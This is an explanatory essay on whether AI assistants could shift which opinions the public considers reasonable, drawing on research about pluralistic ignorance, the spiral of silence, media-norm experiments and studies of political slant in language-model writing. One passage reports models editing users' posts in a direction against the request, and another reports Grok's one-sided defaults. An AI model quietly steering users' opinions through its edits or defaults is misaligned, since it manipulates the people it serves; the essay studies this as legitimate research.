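# Could widely used AI assistants shift which opinions the public considers reasonable?

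## Private opinion, voiced opinion and what counts as reasonable

On most public issues, people believe they can voice some positions without seeming unreasonable and had better keep others to themselves. The positions they believe they can voice make up the acceptable range, which journalists and politicians usually call the Overton window. This range differs from place to place. For example, according to MediaSmarts' *The Hidden News*, a lesson on how journalists choose topics, Canadian news mostly treats the death penalty as beyond discussion, while American news treats it as an ordinary political dispute.

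People judge which opinions are acceptable from what they see and hear, and for a long time much of that came from newspapers, radio and television. AI assistants are a newer source. They are chatbots, or writing or search features in other products, that run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. People can ask them about taxes or immigration, have them summarise an article, or let them finish their sentences. If many people see the same selection of positions this way, their idea of what a reasonable person may say could change.

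### A town of 100 people

Imagine a town of 100 adults who disagree about cars on the high street. Each of them privately holds one of five positions.

| Position | Residents who hold it |
|---|---|
| 1. Ban cars from the whole town centre | 15 |
| 2. Close the high street all week | 20 |
| 3. Close it on Saturdays | 25 |
| 4. Leave it as it is | 30 |
| 5. Turn more of it into parking | 10 |

Private opinion is what a person thinks, whether or not they say it. Here 60 residents want some kind of closure and 40 want none.

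Voiced opinion is what a person says or writes where others can see it. The council holds a public meeting and 20 people speak, most of them shopkeepers worried about trade. Sixteen oppose any closure and four support one, so anyone who judged the town by the meeting would put support at 20%.

A perceived norm is a person's belief about other people. Suppose a researcher now asks every resident how many of the 100 want some closure, and the average guess is 30. That is a descriptive norm, a belief about what others think. An injunctive norm is a belief about what others approve of, and the two can differ. Most residents might believe that few neighbours want the street closed all week, but also that nobody would think less of a person who proposed it. They might expect people to laugh at a ban on cars in the whole centre, or at a plan for more parking. The town's acceptable range would then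 run from position 2 to position 4. This range depends mainly on injunctive norms, although people often guess what others approve of from what they think is common.

So private support for closure is 60%, voiced support is 20% and perceived support is 30%. The majority who favour closure believe they are a minority. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and Dale Miller reviews the research on it in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Members of the group are confident about what the others think, and they are wrong in the same direction. One of the earliest cases comes from Daniel Katz, who surveyed college students for a book that he and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most White fraternity members told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out because they believed that most of the other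 members were against admitting them.

Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do, but both can occur at once. Suppose the 60 supporters of closure guess, on average, that 35 residents want it, while the 40 opponents guess 22.5. The supporters' higher guess reflects false consensus. Both groups guess far below the true 60, which is pluralistic ignorance, and the average of all 100 guesses is still 30.

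A whole town can misjudge its own opinions, often because the people it can see are unrepresentative, as the shopkeepers were. Miller's review describes a 1972 study of Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The researcher, Korte, attributed the mistake to a vocal minority made up of the most liberal students and faculty. Miller also describes mistakes among people who can all see one another. Confused students keep quiet in a lecture for fear of looking stupid, but assume that the others are quiet because they understand. The two mechanisms can reinforce each other, because people who fall silent make the vocal side look even larger. The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence.

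One possible remedy is to tell people how many others actually hold a given view. Brauer and Isenberg (2025), in *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?*, hope that more accurate information about what their peers believe will embolden people to act more inclusively. This hope is reasonable when people misjudge their peers' views because they have seen an unrepresentative sample of them. But meeting more people may only confirm the mistake if those people are hiding their views, so the figures have to come from surveys that let people answer honestly.

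### Politicians, journalists and fellow citizens

The idea of an acceptable range has several origins, and they differ in whose judgement they describe.

Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), in the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections and casts no votes on laws could still influence policy. He arranged the policies on an issue in order, from the least government intervention to the most. For schooling, the line runs from no government involvement to a rule that every child must attend a federally controlled school. The window is the range of neighbouring policies that are politically acceptable, which a politician can support at little electoral risk. Overton drew the line vertically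 so that nobody would read it as left and right. After he died in 2003, his colleagues named the window after him. Lehman (2009), by then the center's president, stressed something that popular use of the term tends to miss, which is that politicians rarely move the window and mostly react to it, while changes in social attitudes move it.

The standard examples support this. The Mackinac Center notes in its introduction to the idea that virtually no politician would now propose banning alcohol again, as the United States once did. By contrast, drunk driving was once tolerated, but after Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, decades of campaigning made it something no candidate would defend. The term is now used well beyond policy, even for men's footwear. In its original sense, though, voters judge what is acceptable, and politicians have to guess what voters will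 decide.

Daniel Hallin, a press scholar, studied American coverage of the Vietnam War for his 1986 book *The Uncensored War*. According to a *Los Angeles Times* review, he examined the *New York Times* from 1961 to 1965 and a sample of network evening news from August 1965 to the ceasefire of January 1973. Hallin drew political coverage as a circle within a circle. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, where journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel no duty to present another side. The outer circle is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which covers elections and legislative debates, and where journalists try to be balanced. The sphere of deviance lies outside both. Journalists leave the views there out of the news, or mention them as examples of what is unacceptable.

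The press critic Jay Rosen, in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), argues that journalists sort views into the spheres without noticing it, and that they take their sense of consensus from the professional political class in Washington. A view that most of the public holds can therefore be treated as deviant. Rosen thought the internet was weakening journalists' power to do this, because readers could now find one another and compare their views. Hallin, replying to Rosen's essay, doubted that opinion online was any closer to what the public thinks, and added that public opinion is often a greater barrier to free thought than control from above.

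The Swedish political scientist Henrik Ekengren Oscarsson coined the term "opinion corridor" (*åsiktskorridor*) in December 2013 for the limits of what Swedes could comfortably debate. He listed views that were common in surveys but rarely voiced in public, including that Sweden should accept fewer refugees, which about 40% of Swedes believed. The study *Managing moods* describes how the term became a way to criticise the power of the media. Some Swedish commentators denied that any such corridor existed, and one called the term a rhetorical device of the far right.

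Researchers can more easily establish how a corridor feels to the people inside it. Uppsala University's *Political intolerance limits debate in Sweden* (2022) reports on a survey sent to a random sample of 3,500 Swedes in autumn 2021. More than half of respondents agreed that they could not speak openly in the current political climate because others might take offence. That figure measures a perceived norm, not how many people would in fact have been offended.

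Sweden also shows that the judges of what is reasonable can disagree. *Folkviljans Förverkligare* (2022), a Swedish study of how far politicians follow voters, argues that the established parties kept up an implicit cartel on migration. Many voters wanted a more restrictive policy, but the established parties disagreed and only the Sweden Democrats offered it. If voters alone set Overton's window, that policy was inside it, though most politicians acted as if it were not. The cartel broke down, and from the 2018 election onwards voters and politicians held roughly the same view on receiving refugees. *A populist turn?* (Ekman and Krzyżanowski, 2021) traces how language about immigration that had once belonged to the far and radical right gradually entered the editorials of quality newspapers after 2015. Yet in the 2021 survey, after these changes, half of Swedes felt unable to speak freely.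 The survey covered more than migration, so it doesn't contradict the other findings, but it is a reason not to infer what one judge considers reasonable from what another does.

### Three ways the range can change

In the high street example, the acceptable range runs from position 2 to position 4, and the residents' private positions average exactly 3. The range could change even if all 100 private opinions stayed the same.

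| What happens to the range | Positions inside it | Residents whose own position is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2, 3, 4 | 25 |
| It moves | 3, 4, 5 | 35 |
| It narrows | 3, 4 | 45 |
| It widens | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

The range might move if the local paper mocks the week-long closure and runs respectful interviews about parking. It might narrow if the mayor and the shopkeepers' association both announce that Saturday closing and the status quo are the only serious options. It might widen if the council publishes an anonymous survey and the 15 people who want cars out of the centre learn that their view is not eccentric. In each case nobody has changed their mind and the average is still 3, but what people say at the next meeting could be quite different.

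An opinion poll that asked only what residents want would miss all three changes. Private opinion can also change while the range of views considered reasonable stays the same. White Americans who had stopped supporting segregation went along with it because they believed that most other White Americans still supported it. Miller notes that this gap between opinion and perceived norm sometimes closes because people come to believe what they wrongly thought everyone else believed.

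### What an assistant's answer depends on

A large language model produces text one fragment at a time by computing which fragments are likely to come next. A company first trains the model on an enormous body of writing, and the positions and tone of that writing affect what the model later produces. People or other models then compare several answers to the same question, and the company trains the model further to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Finally, the assistant's owner gives the model standing instructions before each conversation, such as to avoid taking sides on elections. Any of these could affect an answer about the high street. The training text might hold more essays by cyclists than by shopkeepers, the people comparing answers might like a list of pros and cons, and the owner might prefer that the assistant stay out of local politics. The user's wording also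 matters, and some systems personalise answers using what they have stored or inferred about the user.

Studies of influence, by AI or anything else, usually report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. In the high street example, the average squared distance from the mean opinion of 3 is 1.5, and the SD is the square root of that, about 1.22 positions. To measure a leaflet's effect, a researcher would take the difference in average opinion between people who read it and similar people who did not, then divide it by the SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. In this town, 0.2 SD is a change of about a quarter of a position in the average, equivalent to 25 of the 100 residents each moving one step in the same direction. For 0.5 SD, about 61 residents would have to move one step. The effect size doesn't show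 how many people moved or how far, since six people crossing from one end of the scale to the other would also produce an effect of nearly 0.2 SD. It also depends on the spread of opinion, so the same change in the average would be a larger effect in a town where people already mostly agreed.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that AI assistants could shift what the public considers reasonable is made up of several linked claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Assistants might narrow the range of opinions considered reasonable, widen it or move it, and any of these changes could be welcome or unwelcome depending on the issue.

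1. People perceive an acceptable range, and it affects what they say. If residents spoke their minds at the meeting whatever they thought the neighbours would make of it, a change in the range would hardly matter.

2. Media can change that range. This needs evidence that coverage alters what people believe others think or will tolerate, which is a different matter from evidence that it alters their own opinions.

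3. AI answers present a different range of positions from the one the public holds. An answer can have a slant, meaning that it favours one side. It can also lack breadth, the share of the public's positions that it presents fairly, and an answer with no slant at all may still leave out a view that a third of the country holds.

4. Enough people meet similar answers. A newspaper prints one edition for everybody, whereas an assistant writes a new answer each time. If the answers vary a great deal between users, or if few people ask about politics, the influences may cancel out or never add up to much.

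5. The answers change people's opinions or their perceived norms. Either would do. Someone might read an assistant's summary of the high street dispute, keep exactly the view they had before, and come away thinking that fewer people share it.

6. The changes persist or grow. An effect that fades within a week leaves the range where it was, unless the answers keep renewing it. Growth would need a feedback loop, in which AI output changes what people say, and what they say then changes other people or later AI output.

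## How mass media change what people feel free to say

The first two premises concern people and media in general, so researchers have been able to test them without AI, using radio dramas, television interviews, election results and Reddit threads. Their studies suggest that media might change which opinions are considered acceptable in four ways: telling people what others think, letting everyone know that everyone else has heard the same message, making a stigmatised view safer to voice, and presenting a position so extreme that less extreme ones look moderate. The evidence for the last is much weaker than for the others.

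### Telling people what others think

Noelle-Neumann set out the spiral of silence in 1974 as a loop:

1. People fear isolation, so they keep watch on which opinions are gaining support and which are losing it. They pick up some of this from friends and colleagues, and much of it from the media.
2. Someone who believes that most people disagree with them becomes less willing to speak. Someone who feels part of a majority speaks more readily.
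3. The view with the quieter supporters now comes up less often in conversation and in the news, so it looks rarer than it is.
4. More of its supporters notice this and go quiet, and the loop starts again.

Nobody has to change their mind. Noelle-Neumann also allowed for exceptions, such as a "hard core" who say what they think no matter how few people seem to agree.

The premise that the acceptable range affects what people say depends mostly on step 2, which is also the step that researchers have tested most. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes and colleagues, combined 66 studies and found that people who sense support for their opinion are more willing to express it. The correlation was only about 0.10, which means that people's sense of the opinion climate accounted for about 1% of the variation in their willingness to speak. The connection was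 stronger when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives.

Most research on the spiral of silence looks at a single point in time, although the theory describes a process that unfolds over time. Matthes, in *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, surveyed the same people three times about unemployment. As the theory predicts, changes in how they saw the climate of opinion were correlated with changes in their willingness to speak.

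Silence is hard to study from public records because they leave out the opinions people chose not to post. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) instead surveyed active members of political communities on Reddit about topics such as abortion rights, military spending and affirmative action. For each topic, members chose the view they agreed with, said whether they thought most of the community agreed, and rated how likely they would be to post that view from their main account. The final analysis covered 439 responses from 58 people in twelve communities. People were not inclined to post 72.1% of the time when they thought they were in the minority, but would have posted about half the time when they thought the majority agreed with them. The gap was smaller for upvoting, which is anonymous. People would have upvoted 65% of the views they thought unpopular and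 83% of the ones they thought popular.

Zhao and colleagues left out every opinion that the participant thought the community should not allow, so these people were holding back views they considered fit for discussion. Believing that few others agreed seems to have been enough to keep them quiet.

Those rates also give a rough idea of how far a spiral might go. In the town from the previous section, 60 of 100 residents want the high street closed to cars but believe they are a minority. If they spoke 28% of the time and their opponents spoke 50% of the time, about 17 supporters and 20 opponents would speak, and a listener would put support at 46%. Because that is below half, the supporters would go on believing they were outnumbered, but their view would not vanish from public debate. At these rates, a majority of up to about 64% could stay hidden, while a larger one would start to sound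 like a majority and the mistake would correct itself.

The survey recorded what 58 Reddit users expected to do, which may differ from what they did and from what townspeople would do. It is also correlational, so a dislike of arguments might explain both people's silence and their suspicion that others disagree, although Zhao and colleagues adjusted for a general tendency to self-censor. An experiment provides stronger evidence of cause. In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) corrected people's mistaken beliefs about how many others were concerned about climate change, and those who were concerned themselves became more willing to discuss it. They had kept quiet partly because they expected to seem less competent if others disagreed.

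Media affect step 1 of the loop by supplying the sample from which people estimate what everyone else thinks. Even a small sample can change these estimates. Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, found that showing people a handful of individual opinions posted online considerably changed their estimates of public support for expelling violent immigrants. The sample can also be skewed. On r/politics, one of Reddit's largest political communities, Zhao and colleagues classed 74.4% of the linked news content as liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. Self-silencing may explain only part of that gap, since liberal members might enjoy posting more.

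### Knowing that others have heard it too

Someone can learn from a message what is normal without learning whether anyone else received it. Information is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters for norms because defying a norm is safer when others join in. For example, a villager who wants to confront a violent neighbour wants to be sure that the rest of the street will support them.

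The best-known field experiment on media and norms took place in Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the 1994 genocide. Ten years later a non-governmental organisation, LaBenevolencija, produced the radio soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), about two fictional communities that fight over land and government favours. Two young people from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, matched twelve communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear this programme and the other a soap opera about health. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Once a month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to each group.

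At the end of the year, the two sets of listeners held much the same personal beliefs about how violence starts, whether bystanders share responsibility and whether marriage between groups helps keep the peace. The few differences went against the programme's message. For example, its listeners were less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. But the two sets differed on how people ought to behave. For someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, listening to *Musekeweya* lowered that chance to roughly 40%. Its listeners were also more likely to disagree that a person who objects to something should keep quiet.

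The two sets of listeners also differed in what they said in front of their neighbours. In private interviews, both agreed equally that there was mistrust in their community. But when the researchers asked again in groups of ten neighbours, 39% of comments in the health-programme groups flatly denied any mistrust, compared with 7% in the *Musekeweya* groups. At the farewell party, each community had to decide how to share a stereo. The usual opening proposal was to hand it to the local authority. Only one dissenting opinion followed across the six health-programme communities, compared with seven across the six *Musekeweya* communities.

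Some of the statements that Paluck counted as social norms, such as "It is naive to trust", are about what the respondent thinks people should do, which is close to a personal belief. Agreement with the statement that most plainly describes other people, "There is mistrust in my community", did not change. The participants' behaviour is therefore better evidence than their questionnaire answers. Paluck also could not separate the effect of the programme from the effect of hearing it with others, since everyone listened in a group.

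Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, did separate them, in an indigenous village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. Hills kept part of the village from hearing the loudspeaker on the town hall roof. Arias and a local partner organisation produced a 57-minute soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent, and broadcast it once over the loudspeaker. They also invited a random selection of households within earshot to listen together next to the town hall. They gave a random selection of households out of earshot the same programme on a CD to play at home, and hinted that it was an exclusive preview. Over the next few days they surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

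| How the household could hear the programme | Perceived rejection of violence, compared with households that got nothing |
|---|---|
| Invitation to listen together | 0.63 SD higher |
| Loudspeaker only | 0.43 SD higher |
| CD at home | 0.14 SD lower, within the range of chance |

The table shows how far people believed that their neighbours saw violence against women as a serious problem. People invited to the gathering were also 20 percentage points more likely than CD listeners to sign a petition for a women's support group. Only about one in four invited households attended, so much of the effect probably came from knowing about the event or hearing it from home.

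The script told listeners what the village thought instead of lecturing them, with lines such as "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong". The households with the CD also heard those lines, but their beliefs about the village did not change. In this case, a claim about what others think had no visible effect unless people could tell that others had heard it.

I would not want to rest too much on 59 CD listeners and a single village. -- 

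Hills determined which households could hear the broadcast, so exposure was not randomly assigned, although Arias found that households within and outside its range were alike in their recorded characteristics. Arias suggests that private persuasion could work better on less sensitive issues, where people worry less about their neighbours. As a side effect, people who could hear the broadcast in public became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they had learned how common the problem was.

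Common knowledge may be easier to create locally. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (González-Torres, 2022), a study of community radio during the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, starts from the idea that local stations can have particular power over norms because their listeners know that the people around them are hearing the same thing.

A national institution can sometimes change what people across a whole country think others believe. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage, and nearly every American news outlet reported it. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Within weeks, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. The survey had no comparison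 group that missed the news, so it cannot establish that the ruling caused the shift. In a controlled experiment that Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling, people who read that a favourable decision was likely changed both their perception of the norm and their own attitudes.

### Making a stigmatised view safer to voice

Some opinions cost the speaker something even when plenty of people share them. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, describe the choice with a simple model. A person speaks if

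β(w + t) > γ(a − t̄)

The left side is the satisfaction of speaking, where *w* is how much good the person thinks the policy would do for society and *t* is their personal taste for it, which might include prejudice. The right side is the stigma, which grows as the audience's estimate of the person's taste after hearing them speak, *a*, rises above the average taste, *t̄*. The weights β and γ are how much the person cares about speaking their mind and about what others think of them, respectively.

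Suppose a resident wants to ban cars from the whole town centre. Set both weights to 1 and the average taste to 0, and let *w* be 1 and *t* be 2, so that speaking is worth 3 to her. Her neighbours assume that only a zealot would propose this, so they would put her taste at 4 if she did. The stigma of 4 exceeds the 3 she gains by speaking, so she keeps quiet. Then the local paper reports a hospital study that links traffic to asthma. If she mentions the study, her neighbours can suppose that it persuaded an ordinary person, and their estimate drops to 2. She now speaks, even if she already knew about the link. CEPR's *Rationales and social cover*, a summary of the research, calls this protection "social cover".

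To test this, the researchers had left-leaning Americans read a *Washington Post* article in which a criminologist argued that more police officers mean less violent crime. Participants could then join a campaign against defunding the police and post a tweet about it. Every tweet linked to the article, and the tweets differed only in whether they implied that the person had read it before or after joining the campaign. People were 11 percentage points more likely to post when the tweet implied that they had read it before joining. The timing made no difference for tweets about causes that carried less stigma.

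Audiences were less likely to punish someone whose tweet included an excuse. When other participants could deny the tweeter a $1 bonus, 47% did so if the tweet gave no excuse and about 40% did if it gave one. A parallel experiment asked conservatives to tweet in favour of deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico, with a Fox News clip as the excuse. The excuse raised the share who posted by 17 percentage points, from 47%, but the share of the audience that withheld the bonus fell only from 80% to about 73%.

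Giving a reason for a dissenting opinion protects a speaker's reputation only if the audience believes the reason could have changed the speaker's mind. If only intolerant people follow a source, citing it makes the speaker look worse. *Justifying Dissent* points out that this gives campaigners a motive to portray a source as fringe, which can work even when the campaigners' own view is unpopular. At the time of the experiments, only 25% of Democrats privately wanted to cut police funding, yet opposing cuts in front of other Democrats still felt risky.

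A stigmatised view also becomes safer to express when people learn that it is common, because fewer listeners will then disapprove. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) varied how common people thought such a view was, without deceiving anyone. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county, while Donald Trump won its wider metropolitan area. In 2018 the researchers recruited 1,600 people from the area and told each one of these two facts at random. They offered a small payment to anyone who would authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half of the participants anonymity and gave the other half reason to think that people in their area would see their decision.

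| Share who authorised the donation | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 30% | 31% |
| In public | 20% | 33% |

The news removed people's reluctance to be seen donating, but it did not make them more hostile to immigration, since the private figures are almost the same. It also changed what they believed about their neighbours. Those told of a Trump win thought that 50% of local voters held anti-immigrant views, compared with 43% among those told of a Clinton win. However, participants gave these estimates after the donation, so some may have adjusted them to justify what they had just done.

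In a follow-up, about 1,800 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in a place where Trump had won, presumably because those donors might only have been trying to fit in. News about a view's popularity can therefore change both what people dare to do and how others judge them for it. Neither experiment involved a broadcaster, but a single true sentence about an election, of the sort any news source might supply, was enough to produce these effects.

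An outlet might also lend a speaker some of its standing, which is a common worry when broadcasters invite extremists on air. In *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, Bolet and Foos (2025) tested this with real Sky News interviews of Blair Cottrell in Australia and Tommy Robinson in Britain. They played extracts of about two minutes to 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons, while comparison groups heard a weather report. In Britain, some participants heard the interviewer challenge Robinson, and others heard a version with the challenges cut out.

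The unchallenged interviews raised agreement with the activists' statements by 3 to 5 percentage points, or 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also led people to think a larger share of the public agreed. When the interviewer pushed back, listeners thought less of Robinson and did not move towards his opinions. Their estimate of how many Britons agreed with him still rose, but by less.

Listeners seem to have raised their estimates because they reasoned that a man whom broadcasters interview must speak for other people. Projection, in which people who had come to agree assumed that others had too, is an unlikely explanation, because estimates rose after the challenged interview without any change in agreement.

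The choice of broadcaster seemed to make little difference. Half of the participants heard an announcer credit the clip to Sky News and half to a YouTube channel, and the results were about the same. Bolet and Foos had predicted that the established channel would have more effect. The result counts against the idea that outlets lend speakers their respectability, at least when the outlet is only named at the start and end of a recording. The effect came from the speaker being heard at all. Credibility matters more when a speaker needs a reason to cite, as in the police experiment.

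### Extreme positions that make others look moderate

In the most popular account of how the Overton window moves, activists deliberately demand something that nobody will accept, which makes a proposal that used to look radical begin to look like a compromise. In the town, someone might campaign to ban private cars from the entire county. Nobody comes to support the ban, but closing the town centre to cars is no longer the most extreme proposal.

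In *Centrist by Comparison* (2017), Gábor Simonovits tested whether seeing an extreme position makes other positions seem more moderate. In survey experiments, he found a contrast effect in which people who saw a more extreme alternative placed other positions on the same side closer to the centre than people who did not see it.

People may judge one proposal more moderate than another and still be uncomfortable defending it at a public meeting. An extreme ally can also be a liability. If the campaigners for a county-wide ban are unpopular enough, residents who want a car-free town centre may keep quiet so that nobody mistakes them for members. In the model above, the extreme campaign might lower the audience's estimate of a moderate speaker's zeal if listeners contrast the two, or raise it if they associate them. Bolet and Foos's participants heard extreme statements and came to think that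 those same statements were more widely shared. This is a different effect from making milder policies look moderate, though both could happen at once.

### Small effects, chosen audiences and media that follow opinion

Most of these effects are small, and the largest were measured in one Mexican village. With a correlation of 0.10, other causes account for nearly all the variation in who speaks and who stays silent. An effect of 0.18 standard deviations is just below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

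Averages may, though, understate the effect on people who risk something by speaking, because studies of willingness to speak also include many people who risk nothing and so have no reason to stay silent. Small changes in belief can also produce larger changes in behaviour when many people are almost ready to speak. In Pittsburgh, people's estimates of how popular anti-immigrant views were rose by 7.5 points, and public donations rose by 13. This is a reason not to dismiss small effects, but it doesn't show that they are usually important.

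Researchers choose who hears a message in an experiment, but in everyday life people choose their own media. Paluck's assistants brought the programme to the listeners every month, and between 35 and 40 of the 40 participants came each time. Bolet and Foos did not let anyone skip the recording, whereas a person at home who detests Tommy Robinson can switch him off. When Arias let people decide whether to attend a gathering, three quarters of the invited households stayed away. Effects in everyday life should therefore be smaller or more concentrated among people who already like what they hear. Those people can still change what they say, since someone who hears only people they agree with may overestimate how many others agree and become bolder. But this would move different audiences in different directions instead of shifting a single range of acceptable opinions shared by the whole public.

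The hardest objection to answer is that media follow opinion. Editors want readers, and broadcasters invite politicians who have just won votes. Bolet and Foos accept that far-right parties' entry into parliament is probably both a result of media coverage and a cause of more. Many Swedes had wanted a more restrictive immigration policy long before newspaper editorials took up harder language on the subject after 2015. Experiments with random assignment show that a broadcast can change a norm, but not how much of any historical change began with broadcasters.

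Paluck's results hint at a middle position, in which media seldom create opinions and mostly affect whether people voice the ones they already hold. Rwandan custom had long celebrated marriage between groups, and many Rwandans may have been dissatisfied with the rule against speaking out. Paluck suggests that campaigns may work best when they reinforce ideas that are already gaining support in a culture. In Pittsburgh, too, the people who became willing to donate publicly after the news had already been willing to do so in private. Changing what people voice would still be enough to shift which opinions the public considers acceptable.

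Little is known about how long these effects last. Arias surveyed people within days. Bolet and Foos measured outcomes immediately and then, for ethical reasons, corrected what participants had heard. Paluck measured effects after a year of listening, but did not test whether they lasted after the programme ended.

### What to check in AI assistants

According to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*, Noelle-Neumann thought that media were powerful when they had three properties: ubiquity (they are everywhere), cumulativeness (they repeat themselves) and consonance (they agree with one another). The experiments suggest further conditions.

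| Condition | Evidence from older media | What to find out about AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agree with one another | Noelle-Neumann's theory | Whether different assistants favour the same positions and leave out the same ones |
| The message reaches many people, repeatedly | Monthly episodes for a year in Rwanda, though one broadcast was enough in Oaxaca | How many people ask about politics, and how often |
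| People learn something about what others think | Election results in Pittsburgh, interviews in Britain and Australia | Whether users take an answer as a sign of what the public believes |
| People know that others received the message | Loudspeaker and CD in Oaxaca | Whether users assume that everyone gets a similar answer |
| The audience accepts the source as a reason | Tweets about the police and deportation | Whether "the assistant told me" protects a speaker or embarrasses them |
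| Some people already hold the view in private | Private donations in Pittsburgh | Whether answers touch on opinions that many people hold but few voice |

Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration in private is most like the Oaxaca households that played the CD alone, and those households did not change their view of their neighbours. If assistants work like the CD, even a strong slant might not change perceived norms. They could work more like the loudspeaker if people come to assume that everyone else is asking the same assistant and getting the same reply. An assistant could also give people reasons to cite for their opinions, as the newspaper article did. Citing them could work even if listeners had not seen the assistant's answer, as long as they believed it could have changed a reasonable person's mind.

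## Which positions AI answers favour

Noelle-Neumann thought that media were powerful partly because they agreed with one another. For AI assistants, it therefore matters which side their answers favour and whether different assistants favour the same side. The third premise has two parts, this kind of slant and breadth.

Whether an AI answer counts as slanted depends on what a researcher compares it with, such as the midpoint of a questionnaire, the average voter or the opinion the user started with. The same assistant can look neutral by one of these comparisons and partisan by another.

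### Three ways to measure slant

The simplest way to measure which positions a language model favours is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. This takes little effort, and the model's answers can be compared directly with those of voters or politicians who answered the same questions. But people seldom ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire; they ask it to explain a proposal or draft a letter. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be fairly neutral on an abstract left–right scale and still produce tough-on-crime language about gang violence. A model's edits can even lean against its stated opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), several models wrote favourable statements about atheism when asked for one, but tended to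 make people's posts on the subject less favourable when polishing them.

Researchers can get closer to what users see by requesting many texts, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, and rating which side each one takes. But the result depends on which requests they choose, how they word them and who rates the texts. The rater is often another language model, which may have a slant of its own. A single rating also doesn't show which arguments a text contains. Two essays in favour of longer prison sentences get the same score even if one is about victims and the other is about the authority of the state.

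The third method compares an assistant's answer with the user's known opinion. Only this method can show that the same answer is to the left of one person's opinion and to the right of another's, or that an assistant has no fixed position because it agrees with whoever is asking. It requires real people whose opinions have been measured, or simulated people. The results can be misread, because an answer that differs from the user's opinion has not necessarily changed it.

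Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, list some unusual methods of measuring models' political leanings. In one, researchers had models write limericks about politicians from different parties and measured how kind the limericks were.

### Near the middle in Sweden, with one exception

Bruinsma and colleagues used the second method before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular online quizzes that match voters to parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each of the 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings: one that called the proposal a good idea, one that called it a bad idea and one that did neither. Six models answered every request once, producing 148,302 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text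 on a five-point scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it, or marked it as a refusal.

The models usually argued for whichever side the request named. They argued in favour 83% to 93% of the time when told that the proposal was good, and against it at least 97% of the time when told that it was bad. The slant in these systems therefore lies in how they answer when a request names no side, and people can usually get the other side's case by asking for it.

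By default, OpenAI's model, the one behind ChatGPT, wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral tended to support the same proposals most strongly. Grok's pattern of support differed most from the other models', mainly on migration, crime and gender. The scores below run from −2, for texts wholly against a proposal, to +2, for texts wholly in favour.

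| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Let courts send children to prison | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

Oddly, the other five models' texts in the right-hand column supported both a third legal gender and repealing the law that makes it easier to change legal gender. They also supported prison for children. This is probably because the models tend to argue for whatever proposal they are given. Even the neutral requests could invite this, since one example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model produced mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues under the neutral framing, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading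 that as political support. The gap between the two columns is better evidence than either column alone. Grok moved in the conservative direction on both gender proposals, towards the repeal and against a third legal gender, and a habit of agreeing cannot produce that.

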